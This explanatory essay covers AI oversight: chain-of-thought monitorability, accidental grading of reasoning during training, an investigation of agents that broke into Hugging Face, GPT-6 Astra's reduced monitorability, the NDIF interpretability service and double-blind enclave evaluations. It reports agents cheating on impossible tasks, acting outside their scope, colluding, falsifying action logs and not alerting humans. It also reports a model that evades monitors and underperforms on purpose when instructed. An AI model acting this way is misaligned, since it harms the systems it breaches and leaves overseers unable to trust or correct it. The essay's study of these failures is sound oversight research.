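The paper's contributors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and other companies, the UK AI Security Institute, and several research groups. They wrote as individuals, so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything.

Their main warning is about training. Developers train reasoning models largely by trial and error. A grader scores the final result, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the result, the model gains nothing by making its chain of thought look good, so an intention to cheat can show up there.

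Suppose a programming task is impossible to solve honestly. A model gets 1 point for passing the tests, and to discourage cheating, the developer takes away 1 point whenever the chain of thought mentions it. Failing honestly scores 0, and so does cheating openly (1 − 1), but cheating without mentioning it scores 1. Training therefore favours a model that cheats silently. OpenAI's researchers have shown that penalties like this can have that effect.

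Korbak and colleagues describe ways a model's reasoning could become harder to monitor even if developers don't grade its text. With enough trial-and-error training, the reasoning could drift away from ordinary English, since only the result is rewarded. Training the final answers to look good could also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. And a new kind of model might do its long reasoning in activations, without writing it down.

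The paper asks developers to develop good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. The paper doesn't ask developers to preserve monitorability in every case. If supervising the reasoning made a model much better behaved and only slightly less monitorable, a developer could reasonably accept the loss.

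Korbak and colleagues also decline to recommend that companies show chains of thought to users. More readers would find more problems, but a company whose customers can read embarrassing sentences has a reason to train those sentences away, which might destroy the information that monitors need. Giving full access to auditors and investigators, but not to the public, would avoid some of that pressure.

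### Who pays for readable reasoning

The developer bears most of the cost of keeping reasoning readable. If it goes back to an earlier version of the model, it wastes training it has already paid for, and if it rejects a more efficient design, it may lose customers to a rival that adopts that design. Customers, auditors, governments and anyone the model might harm all share the benefits.

Suppose a change in training would save a developer $10 million a year but make serious failures harder to catch, raising the expected harm by $30 million. If $4 million of that harm would fall on the developer through repairs, lawsuits and lost business, the change would leave it $6 million better off, while society as a whole, including the developer, would be $20 million worse off. Even a careful developer that isn't hostile to oversight could make this choice.

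Developers use monitoring themselves, so they have some reason to preserve it. But one company's readable models don't make up for another's unreadable ones, which can still cause harm that nobody saw coming. This makes monitorability close to a weakest-link good. As with the security of model weights, the theory supports setting a minimum standard for every frontier developer rather than appealing to the most willing ones.

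Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much monitorability such a standard should require. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes what a developer would have to show to base a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) on reading a model's reasoning. The developer would need to test what dangerous things the model can do without writing out its reasoning. It would also need to keep the written reasoning monitorable, or train another model to translate it into text people can follow.

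Even companies that mean to protect the chain of thought have failed. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the scoring system during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after an earlier mistake of this kind.

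OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it found that graders had access to them in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analysis found no clear loss of monitorability, although it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI showed a draft of the analysis to Redwood Research and changed it in response to the most important criticisms. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis, welcomes OpenAI's openness to feedback, and argues that companies should routinely get outside feedback on whether their evidence supports their claims.

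To their credit, both companies disclosed their mistakes. An outsider who tested only the finished models would have had little chance of finding them, because the evidence was in the training records. A regulator enforcing a rule against grading the chain of thought would need access to those records, or an auditor who had it.

### What the agents wrote during the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers read what the agents had written. Two were from METR, which evaluates frontier models, and one was from Redwood. The researchers' report is the most detailed public example so far of using chains of thought to investigate an incident.

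*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files. The tests should have kept the agents apart, but about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first said the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. The agents' chains of thought suggested a different main motive. Wijk and colleagues used their own AI agents to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing for several reasons per agent.

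| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand the scoring program in about 60 of the 100 cases, and to find solutions or records in about 30. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do in the required way. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but they expected the scoring program to check their method. OpenAI hadn't included such a check. A log of their actions would have shown the agents searching another company's systems, but not that they did so because of this mistaken belief.

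The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. If impossible tasks push agents to look for ways to cheat, a developer can remove those tasks, or at least isolate the agents much more strictly before running them. A company that thought its agents were only trying to steal answers might just have hidden the answers better.

The agents' reasoning also showed that they often knew they were acting outside their task. One noted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few limited what they did, and at least one refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to do so.

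The messages showed that the agents divided up the work. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the others. One agent promised to do this and then became reluctant. Another pressed it to keep its word, and the reluctant agent's reasoning indicates that it gave in. Investigators could hardly have inferred such bargaining from the agents' actions alone. The coordination didn't always work, and some agents got in each other's way.

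Wijk and colleagues also found that many of the agents were inclined to tamper with the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, and the ones they found were all small tests. But the agents did not seem inclined to disguise their chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues guess that this is because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents may never have learned to guard against a grader reading them, though they say the agents might instead have got the idea from reading about the benchmark. If the first explanation is right, the restraint that Korbak and colleagues asked for helped make this investigation possible.

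### How far to trust the investigation

The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, too little time for any human team to read all the transcripts. One person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 working years even if each transcript had been only a million tokens long, and many were several times that. The researchers therefore relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack.

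Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were analysing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, and they didn't have time to check the labels in the table in detail. In the research priorities agreed in Singapore, Bengio and colleagues warn of the same problem inside AI companies, where people may struggle to verify the oversight as developers use AI to oversee AI.

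The labels, the agents' messages and the projects they worked on all support the finding about the scoring program, though the exact percentages are less certain. The researchers couldn't run the main model themselves, so they couldn't test whether it would have behaved differently if, for example, the tasks had been possible.

OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the dates and agreed the questions in advance. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 word-for-word extracts from the chains of thought, so readers can't check most of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues say the unmarked removals weren't important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies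 from inviting outsiders again.

Commenters discussing *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong found these terms too restrictive. One argued that the investigation wasn't independent in any ordinary sense, because future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. This commenter wanted AI incidents handled more like transport accidents, with a neutral body that controls its own report. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the researchers back to see more data, and that the result was much better than having only the company's account.

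METR didn't take payment for the work, but OpenAI provided computing credits worth about $400,000. The report is free for everyone, while the full transcripts remain with OpenAI. METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Legal duties to report incidents could help with the logging, but investigators would also need a right to see the full chains of thought, and companies would have to keep them.

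Readable reasoning also does little to stop an attack if nobody acts on it in time. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that in August the company expanded its monitoring of chains of thought and added a rule that a flagged process stops unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

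### GPT-6 Astra

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". It was already studying whether a model could deliberately reshape its reasoning in response to monitoring, which would make tests overestimate the model's safety. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

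When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection on sabotage tasks. These results don't show that it hides things on its own initiative. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra* doubts that OpenAI's evidence justifies that much confidence.

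Astra's reasoning tended to reveal less than GPT-5.6 Sol's even when Astra wrote as much. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths", so the decline isn't just a result of Astra writing less.

Forkast, a news site, attributes the change to recurrent depth, a design that passes activations through some of the same layers several times before the model writes a token. OpenAI's *Safety overview* doesn't mention this. Korbak and colleagues had cited recurrent depth as an example of a design that might let models reason without writing. A 60-layer model that could pass through all its layers four times would have room for 240 steps in a row, enough to do the 200-step calculation without writing anything. Forkast also reports that Astra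 scored 60.9% on a measure of control over its chain of thought, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the monitor that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less there. To separate that from better behaviour, OpenAI would need a measure that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, such as checking the effects of its actions.

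Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, had helped write the 2025 joint paper. OpenAI met the paper's request for disclosure by publishing the decline. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI met the request to use such results in release decisions, because the paper set no minimum for monitorability and allowed developers to weigh it against better behaviour. OpenAI released Astra with additional monitoring whenever outside users have it operate software tools, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power.

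OpenAI says preserving monitorability remains "a core goal" of its research. Its policy against grading the chain of thought addresses only one of the threats Korbak and colleagues identified, and it wouldn't prevent a loss of monitorability caused by a new model design. OpenAI also says the results reinforce the need for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. Methods that read activations are the obvious candidates, but in the blind audits they still missed many hidden behaviours and raised false alarms.

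## Public access to the insides of large models: the National Deep Inference Fabric

Reading a large model's activations requires its weights and a computer large enough to run it. Many large models' weights are free to download, but few universities own a computer that can run them. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US government funds, runs large open-weight models on shared machines and lets researchers read and change their activations over the internet for free. ("Inference" here means running a trained model.) The software is a public good that anyone can copy, but the computing time is limited and goes to users with a link to the United States.

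### Too large for a university

The chips that run a model have to hold its weights in memory. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. A high-end research chip typically holds 80 gigabytes, so a laboratory would need at least 11 of them. It would also have to split the model between several machines and adapt its experiment to the split model. Companies that sell access to their models handle this for customers, but they normally give only black-box access.

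To see how this affects research, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, identified the largest open-weight model studied in each of 184 interpretability papers. They compared the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, even though much better open-weight models had become available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that hardware and engineering are part of the reason. Another reason may be that new methods are quicker to develop on small models, which free access to large ones wouldn't change.

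### Sending the experiment to the model

Interpretability researchers usually mix the code for their experiment with the code that runs the model, so whoever designs the experiment also has to run the model. NNsight, the free library behind NDIF, separates the two. The researcher writes ordinary code in a marked block, and NNsight records each step and where it connects to the model's own calculation, rather than running the code immediately. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this record an intervention graph, which is unrelated to an attribution graph.

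If the researcher sets "remote=True", NNsight sends the record to NDIF's server, which already has the model in memory. The server runs the model on the researcher's prompt, reads or changes activations at the places the record specifies, and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example that uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and the prompt "The truth is the". They pick three neurons, numbers 394, 5490 and 8929, in a layer about halfway through the model. The code sets the activations of those neurons at the last word to 10, and the remaining layers run as usual on the altered values. The server sends back a score for every possible next token, and the researcher looks up the highest. With this change, the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

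The change in the neurons caused the change in the answer, because nothing else differed between the two runs. To support the claim that these neurons represent truth in general, a researcher would also have to try other prompts and check that changing three neurons chosen at random doesn't have the same effect.

The altered step takes three lines of code. Repeating the experiment on the 405-billion-parameter version wouldn't require any new hardware. The researcher would change the model's name and look for the relevant neurons again, since their positions differ from model to model.

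Returning only the results also saves time. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each produces 16,384 numbers per token. For a text of 1,000 tokens, these numbers take up about 4 gigabytes, while the score for one word takes up a few bytes. Downloading the 4 gigabytes at 60 megabytes a second would take more than a minute. An earlier project, Petals, spreads a model across volunteers' computers, but a researcher who wants to change an activation has to download it, edit it and send it back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that NDIF and Petals ran a model at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations.

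### One loaded model, many users

A supercomputing centre normally gives each researcher exclusive use of a machine for a time, and the researcher has to load the model onto it. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, loading time grew almost in proportion to the model's size. With NDIF, the model was already loaded, so loading time was negligible. Sending the experiment over the network added roughly the same delay for every model, so NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

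Sharing saves even more money than time. Suppose a machine that can hold a large model costs $30 an hour, and 20 researchers each need three minutes of computing during an eight-hour day. Reserving a machine for each of them for the day would cost $4,800 in total, while sharing one would cost $240 and still leave it idle for seven of the eight hours.

At that point another user costs almost nothing, and computing time behaves much like a non-rival good. At 160 users, the machine is busy all day and each new experiment delays someone else's, so computing time becomes rival, though the software remains non-rival however many people use it.

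Users who share a model also need protection from one another. If one researcher's changes to the model's neurons persisted, the next researcher would get false results without knowing why. Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic, lets researchers run any code alongside a model, which is unsafe on a shared copy, so each researcher needs a separate one. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NDIF accepts only intervention graphs. The changes in a graph affect that user's run but not the original model. Users also can't edit the stored weights directly, and they need the model provider's permission if the provider restricts access. The published benchmarks measure speed, but a company with secret weights would also want to know how well the isolation withstands an attack.

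### Who pays and who uses it

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for most of this service. It announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University in Boston, which leads the project. HigherGov's record of the award, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, shows that the grant runs from May 2024 to April 2028 and that NSF had committed $6.19 million by August 2025. NSF separately funds the computers, which are at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI* reports a further payment for the two systems the service uses, so its full cost is more than $9 million. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, has supported some of the researchers.

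NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists one machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips and six machines with four older A40 chips each. In 2026 NDIF offered two smaller Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 (671 billion) as "warm", which presumably means that users have to wait while the model loads. The eight H200s have about 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. Llama 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, and R1 would take about 671 even at one byte per weight, so the machine can hold either model but not both. A researcher who needs R1 may have to wait for someone else to finish with Llama.

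The home page lists more than 1,200 members of the project's Discord chat but not the number of registered users. People can join the chat without running an experiment. The page also puts the number of published papers that used NDIF or NNsight at more than 110, while NDIF's list of research using the shared service has 32. NNsight also works on a researcher's own computer, which probably explains much of the difference.

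*NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract by the project's team, credits the service with findings on how models represent the same concept in several languages, how they reason about what other people believe, and how they process sentences. It is less clear which findings depended on the service. Researchers could have studied a model with 8 billion parameters without NDIF, because it fits on a single chip of a kind many departments own. The best measure of the grant's effect would be the number of papers that used NDIF to study models with 70 billion parameters or more, which need several chips.

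Anyone in the world can use the software. Ecosyste.ms' *National Deep Inference Fabric* lists the server's code under the MIT licence, which lets people copy, change and sell it. Other researchers have built on the project. *nnterp* (2025) adds a layer to NNsight that gives different models the same interface, so an experiment written for one runs on another with few changes. *eDIF* (2025) describes a feasibility study for a European version. A university in Bavaria provided the computers for the study, and the American team gave advice.

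The computing time is more restricted. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, it is only for educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. A researcher in Nairobi with neither would need a grant from elsewhere, perhaps an international fund, to pay for computing time. Researchers can share the exact code for a published experiment on DeepSeek R1, so a US agency could ask a university to rerun it. An auditor in Brussels could get the same code but would have to find a machine to run it on.

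### Do findings on open models apply to closed ones?

NDIF can't run Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's closed models because their developers keep the weights secret. Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones by some months. The largest ones on NDIF's home page are further behind, since Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Users can have NDIF load other open models, but a regulator will mostly want to know about the closed products that people use every day.

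Some findings should carry over to closed models. Most of these models are transformers trained on overlapping collections of text, first to predict the next token and then to act as assistants. When researchers repeated Anthropic's Dallas experiment on Google's much smaller Gemma 2, they found the same intermediate step through Texas. If a mechanism keeps appearing in models from different developers, the training task probably tends to produce it, so a closed model trained on the same task is likely to have it too.

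Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue for studying very large models partly because some abilities appear only in the largest ones. If they are right, an 8-billion-parameter model can't stand in for Llama 405B. By the same reasoning, Llama 405B can't stand in for a much more capable closed model. Developers also train their assistants in different ways and may not disclose design changes, so an outsider who studies an ordinary transformer can't be sure that the latest closed model is still one.

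How much this matters depends on the claim. Suppose researchers find that in five open models, features for a certain dialect weaken the features that lead to detailed medical advice. They would then have good reason to test a closed chatbot for the same fault, which takes only black-box access. If the chatbot's advice is worse in that dialect, the finding gives its developer a place to start looking for the cause. If the advice is no worse, the finding doesn't count against that chatbot, however many open models have the fault.

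This approach doesn't work for faults that rarely show in a model's answers, such as a hidden goal or a habit of behaving better during tests. An open model can show that such a fault is possible and give auditors something to practise on, but it can't show whether a particular closed model has it.

Negative results about methods carry over to larger models better than positive ones. AuditBench's auditing agent had white-box tools but still missed most of the planted behaviours in the hardest versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama. A company that relies on similar tools for a larger model should have to show why they would work better there. It may be able to, since a more capable auditor might do better, but even success on Llama wouldn't have shown that the tools work on the larger model.

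The more direct solution is for companies to offer this kind of access to their own models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage this and think it is technically feasible without releasing the weights. The Bau Lab, the Northeastern group behind NDIF, presents such a service as a middle way between closed models, which concentrate knowledge in a few companies, and open ones, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. It cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, which its maker couldn't withdraw after people used it to produce abusive images.

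Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to access. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) describes software that exports a model's activations while the model serves users and reduces performance by less than 7%. Companies' concerns about secrecy are harder to address and require secure forms of access.

### What the US government has promised

NSF's grant paid for access to models. The broader campaign for federal funding of interpretability research got a clearer response in 2025. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, recommended that the government fund interpretability research and name it a strategic priority in its national AI research plan. It also recommended that federal agencies sign research agreements with AI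 companies and interpretability groups, so that experts could look for security weaknesses in AI systems and try to fix them. Finally, it recommended that agencies buying AI for high-stakes uses prefer models that are easier to understand, for example by counting a lack of understanding as part of a model's cost.

The memo's case for public money resembles the public goods argument. It points out that the national plan's strategic priorities are meant for research that industry is unlikely to do because it may bring no quick commercial return. It also warns that time is short, citing company estimates that it will take 5 to 10 years to reliably understand a model's internals and forecasts that human-level systems could arrive as early as 2027.

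The memo is less convincing when it presents interpretability as a way for the US to stay ahead. If American researchers publish a method, every other country can use it. The US could keep the method secret, but then American universities and most American companies couldn't use it either. The investment can still be worthwhile for the US if the method makes the models Americans use safer, even if it also makes everyone else's models safer.

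The purchasing rule would give companies a commercial reason to do the research, which a grant to a university doesn't. But an agency would need a way to rank models by how well people understand them, which the memo concedes is currently difficult. It suggests that NIST, the government's standards institute, could develop measures. Until those exist, a company might win contracts with attractive diagrams of its model's features, although such diagrams are of little use for telling whether the model has a hidden fault.

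The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, which included an item on investing in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Control means keeping an AI system within set limits, and robustness means that it keeps working properly under attack. As DARPA (2026) quotes it, the plan called for a technology development programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan thus adopted much of the memo's first recommendation. In its response to the plan, the Federation of American Scientists again argued for the purchasing rule and the research agreements.

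The programme took more than ten months to appear. In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and officials from defence and intelligence agencies to choose the problems it would address. On 1 June it announced AI Forge, a joint programme with NSF. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the programme by noting that private industry neglects many national security problems in AI because they have no immediate commercial use.

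Universities will do the research. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, collects their proposals, and a governing council chooses which teams present at a "Pitch Day" and then selects the winners. DARPA's request for information describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more that last up to a year. Nearly 130 institutions responded. In late August, the programme's site, run by GovSignals, showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. A later version of the site, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, sets out a second round of research problems and gives 23 October as the date for the next schedule. The interpretability problems include detecting a developing failure early enough to act and establishing what caused it.

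The results may not become public goods. According to *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a summary by the consultancy EverGlade, the programme expects universities to share their intellectual property with the other participants, preferably under open-source licences. Without such a licence, a taxpayer-funded tool could become a club good, available only to the participating universities, companies and agencies. DARPA could avoid this by making open licences a condition of funding, except for results that would help attackers.

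NSF's budget is mixed news for interpretability researchers. NSF asked for $655 million for AI in the 2026 financial year, up from $636 million in 2024, but the share for its computing directorate, which made the NDIF award, would fall from $342 million to $285 million. NSF has also put $75 million, more than eight times the NDIF grant, into an open AI project for science led by the Allen Institute for AI, alongside $77 million from Nvidia. New open models would give NDIF something more recent to host, but it would need chips to run them.

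AI Forge may not fill that gap, because one year of project funding can pay for a study but not for a service that needs staff and newer hardware every year. NDIF's award ends in April 2028, and researchers who write experiments for it will need someone to keep the machines running after that. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare NDIF to the shared instruments used in other sciences, which governments usually pay to operate for decades.

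## Letting outsiders check a model without leaking it

An auditor who wants to know whether a closed model is safe needs to see things its developer keeps secret. But everyone who gets access could leak the weights, the developer's trade secrets or information that helps people do harm. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees the questions may train the model on them, even by accident, and a good score would then be weak evidence that the model is safe.

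In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners reported testing a Gemini model without showing the evaluators its weights or showing Google the questions. Such a test shows only how the model answers. To find out how a developer trained a model or dealt with warning signs, outsiders need to see documents and talk to people. Anthropic and OpenAI promised that kind of access in September 2026 and have since granted part of it.

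### What each kind of access can answer

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to a model, information about it, and time to study it. They place grey-box access, which reveals some of the model's internal numbers, between black-box and white-box access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want auditors to interview staff and read records of how the company makes decisions.

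| Access | A question it can answer | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: inputs and outputs | Does the chatbot give worse medical advice in one dialect? | The evaluator's questions |
| Grey-box: some internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next token | How close did the model come to agreeing to a dangerous request? | Details of the model's design |
| White-box: weights and activations, and permission to train the model | Is the model hiding an ability that a little training would bring out? | The weights, and ways around the safeguards |
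| Documents: training data, test results and internal records | Did training reward the model for cheating? | Training methods and gaps in the company's security |
| Staff: private interviews | Did anyone notice a warning sign, and what did they do about it? | Anything the staff know |

Suppose a model agrees to a particular dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it agree. With grey-box access, the evaluator could use a single run to read the probability that the answer opens with agreement. But token probabilities can also reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used them to work out hidden details of a model's size and design.

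Evaluators also need time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which left little time to repeat a test that went wrong. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while white-box access may suit a model whose release depends on the results.

A developer can give evaluators deeper access without handing over the weights by letting them work through a controlled interface, as researchers do with NDIF. To share documents, companies in other industries use supervised reading rooms and accounts that expire automatically. Charnock and colleagues think such measures would probably contain the risks, though they take staff time that a company may not have to spare. It is harder to stop an evaluator who works for several developers from unintentionally carrying know-how between them.

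### How a double-blind test works

Ordinary black-box testing protects the model's weights but exposes the evaluator's questions, which reach the developer's computers as readable text. The developer can promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that promise. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite research that, by their reading, found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

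Their alternative is confidential computing, which uses a secure enclave, a protected environment inside a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a key from them for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key, which it destroys at the end.

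As each piece of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The signed list of hashes is called an attestation. A user compares these hashes with those the agreed software should produce. Anyone can compute the expected hashes if the software is public and always builds into an identical copy. The user also supplies a random number to include in the attestation, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.

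A double-blind test then goes as follows.

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it, which gives that side the power to switch it off but no other privilege.
2. Both sides request an attestation and check it.
3. If necessary, each side provides a dummy version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
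4. The developer uploads its weights and the evaluator uploads its questions, both through encrypted connections. Each also uploads the code it wants to run.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to whichever side the two have agreed on, and shuts down.

The fifth step is awkward because the code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list includes multiplying two matrices but excludes sending a message over the internet. The evaluator can then approve code it can't fully read, knowing that the code can't send the questions to the developer.

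This rule stops hidden code from leaking the questions, but such code could still change the answers. A developer could hide a filter that makes the model more cautious than the version customers use, or upload different weights. To rule this out, the developer would have to run its public product in enclaves too, so that outsiders could compare the two. Microsoft already offers something close to this. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), its confidential service for running language models publishes a policy, which anyone can verify, listing the approved versions of the model and its software.

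### From five questions to a commercial model

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran the first trial with Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used no secret material. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

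The 2026 pilots used material that was actually confidential. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its own test, so Google saw neither the questions nor the answers.

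MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and that nobody published a safety score. The public knows the method but still doesn't know how Gemini performed.

Trask and colleagues don't give a price or the number of questions. They cite an Nvidia measurement of the extra computing, which was under 5%, and the whole test ran on one H100 chip. Even at $10 an hour, a full day on the machine would cost $240, so legal agreements and code review were almost certainly the larger expense. AVERI took no payment for the work. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, with years of support for PySyft, the software that manages the approvals. Anyone can use PySyft, so the next evaluator won't have to pay to develop it again.

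The pilot fell short of the full design in ways that required more trust in Google. Google's engineers couldn't run Gemini using only open-source functions, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect or check against the approved list. Outsiders couldn't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation. The pilot is therefore good evidence that two organisations can work this way, but weaker evidence that the questions would have been safe from a developer determined to get them.

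Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to matter most for highly sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or by government bodies. A government could test whether a model helps with a nerve agent without giving the company a list of what the government's experts find worrying. Keeping the questions secret would also let it reuse them on the next model, whereas public questions become less useful as models learn the answers.

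Larger models will be harder to test. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes and would fill at least 25 chips like the one in the pilot. These chips would have to exchange data over encrypted links, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that even the timing of the messages could reveal something about the model.

In principle, both sides could also approve tests that go beyond questions and answers, such as code that reads activations or trains the model inside the enclave. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues suggest that outsiders could use NNsight, the library behind NDIF, to propose such experiments without learning the details of a model's design. The 2026 pilots didn't run experiments of this kind, so they couldn't have detected a hidden goal that never showed in the model's answers.

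### Could rival states check each other this way?

Attestations might also help states that have made promises to each other about AI. Suppose two rivals agree that neither will release a model that gives serious help with biological weapons. Each could write half of a test and keep its questions secret. Both would then run the complete test on their own models inside enclaves and exchange the scores and attestations, without revealing any weights.

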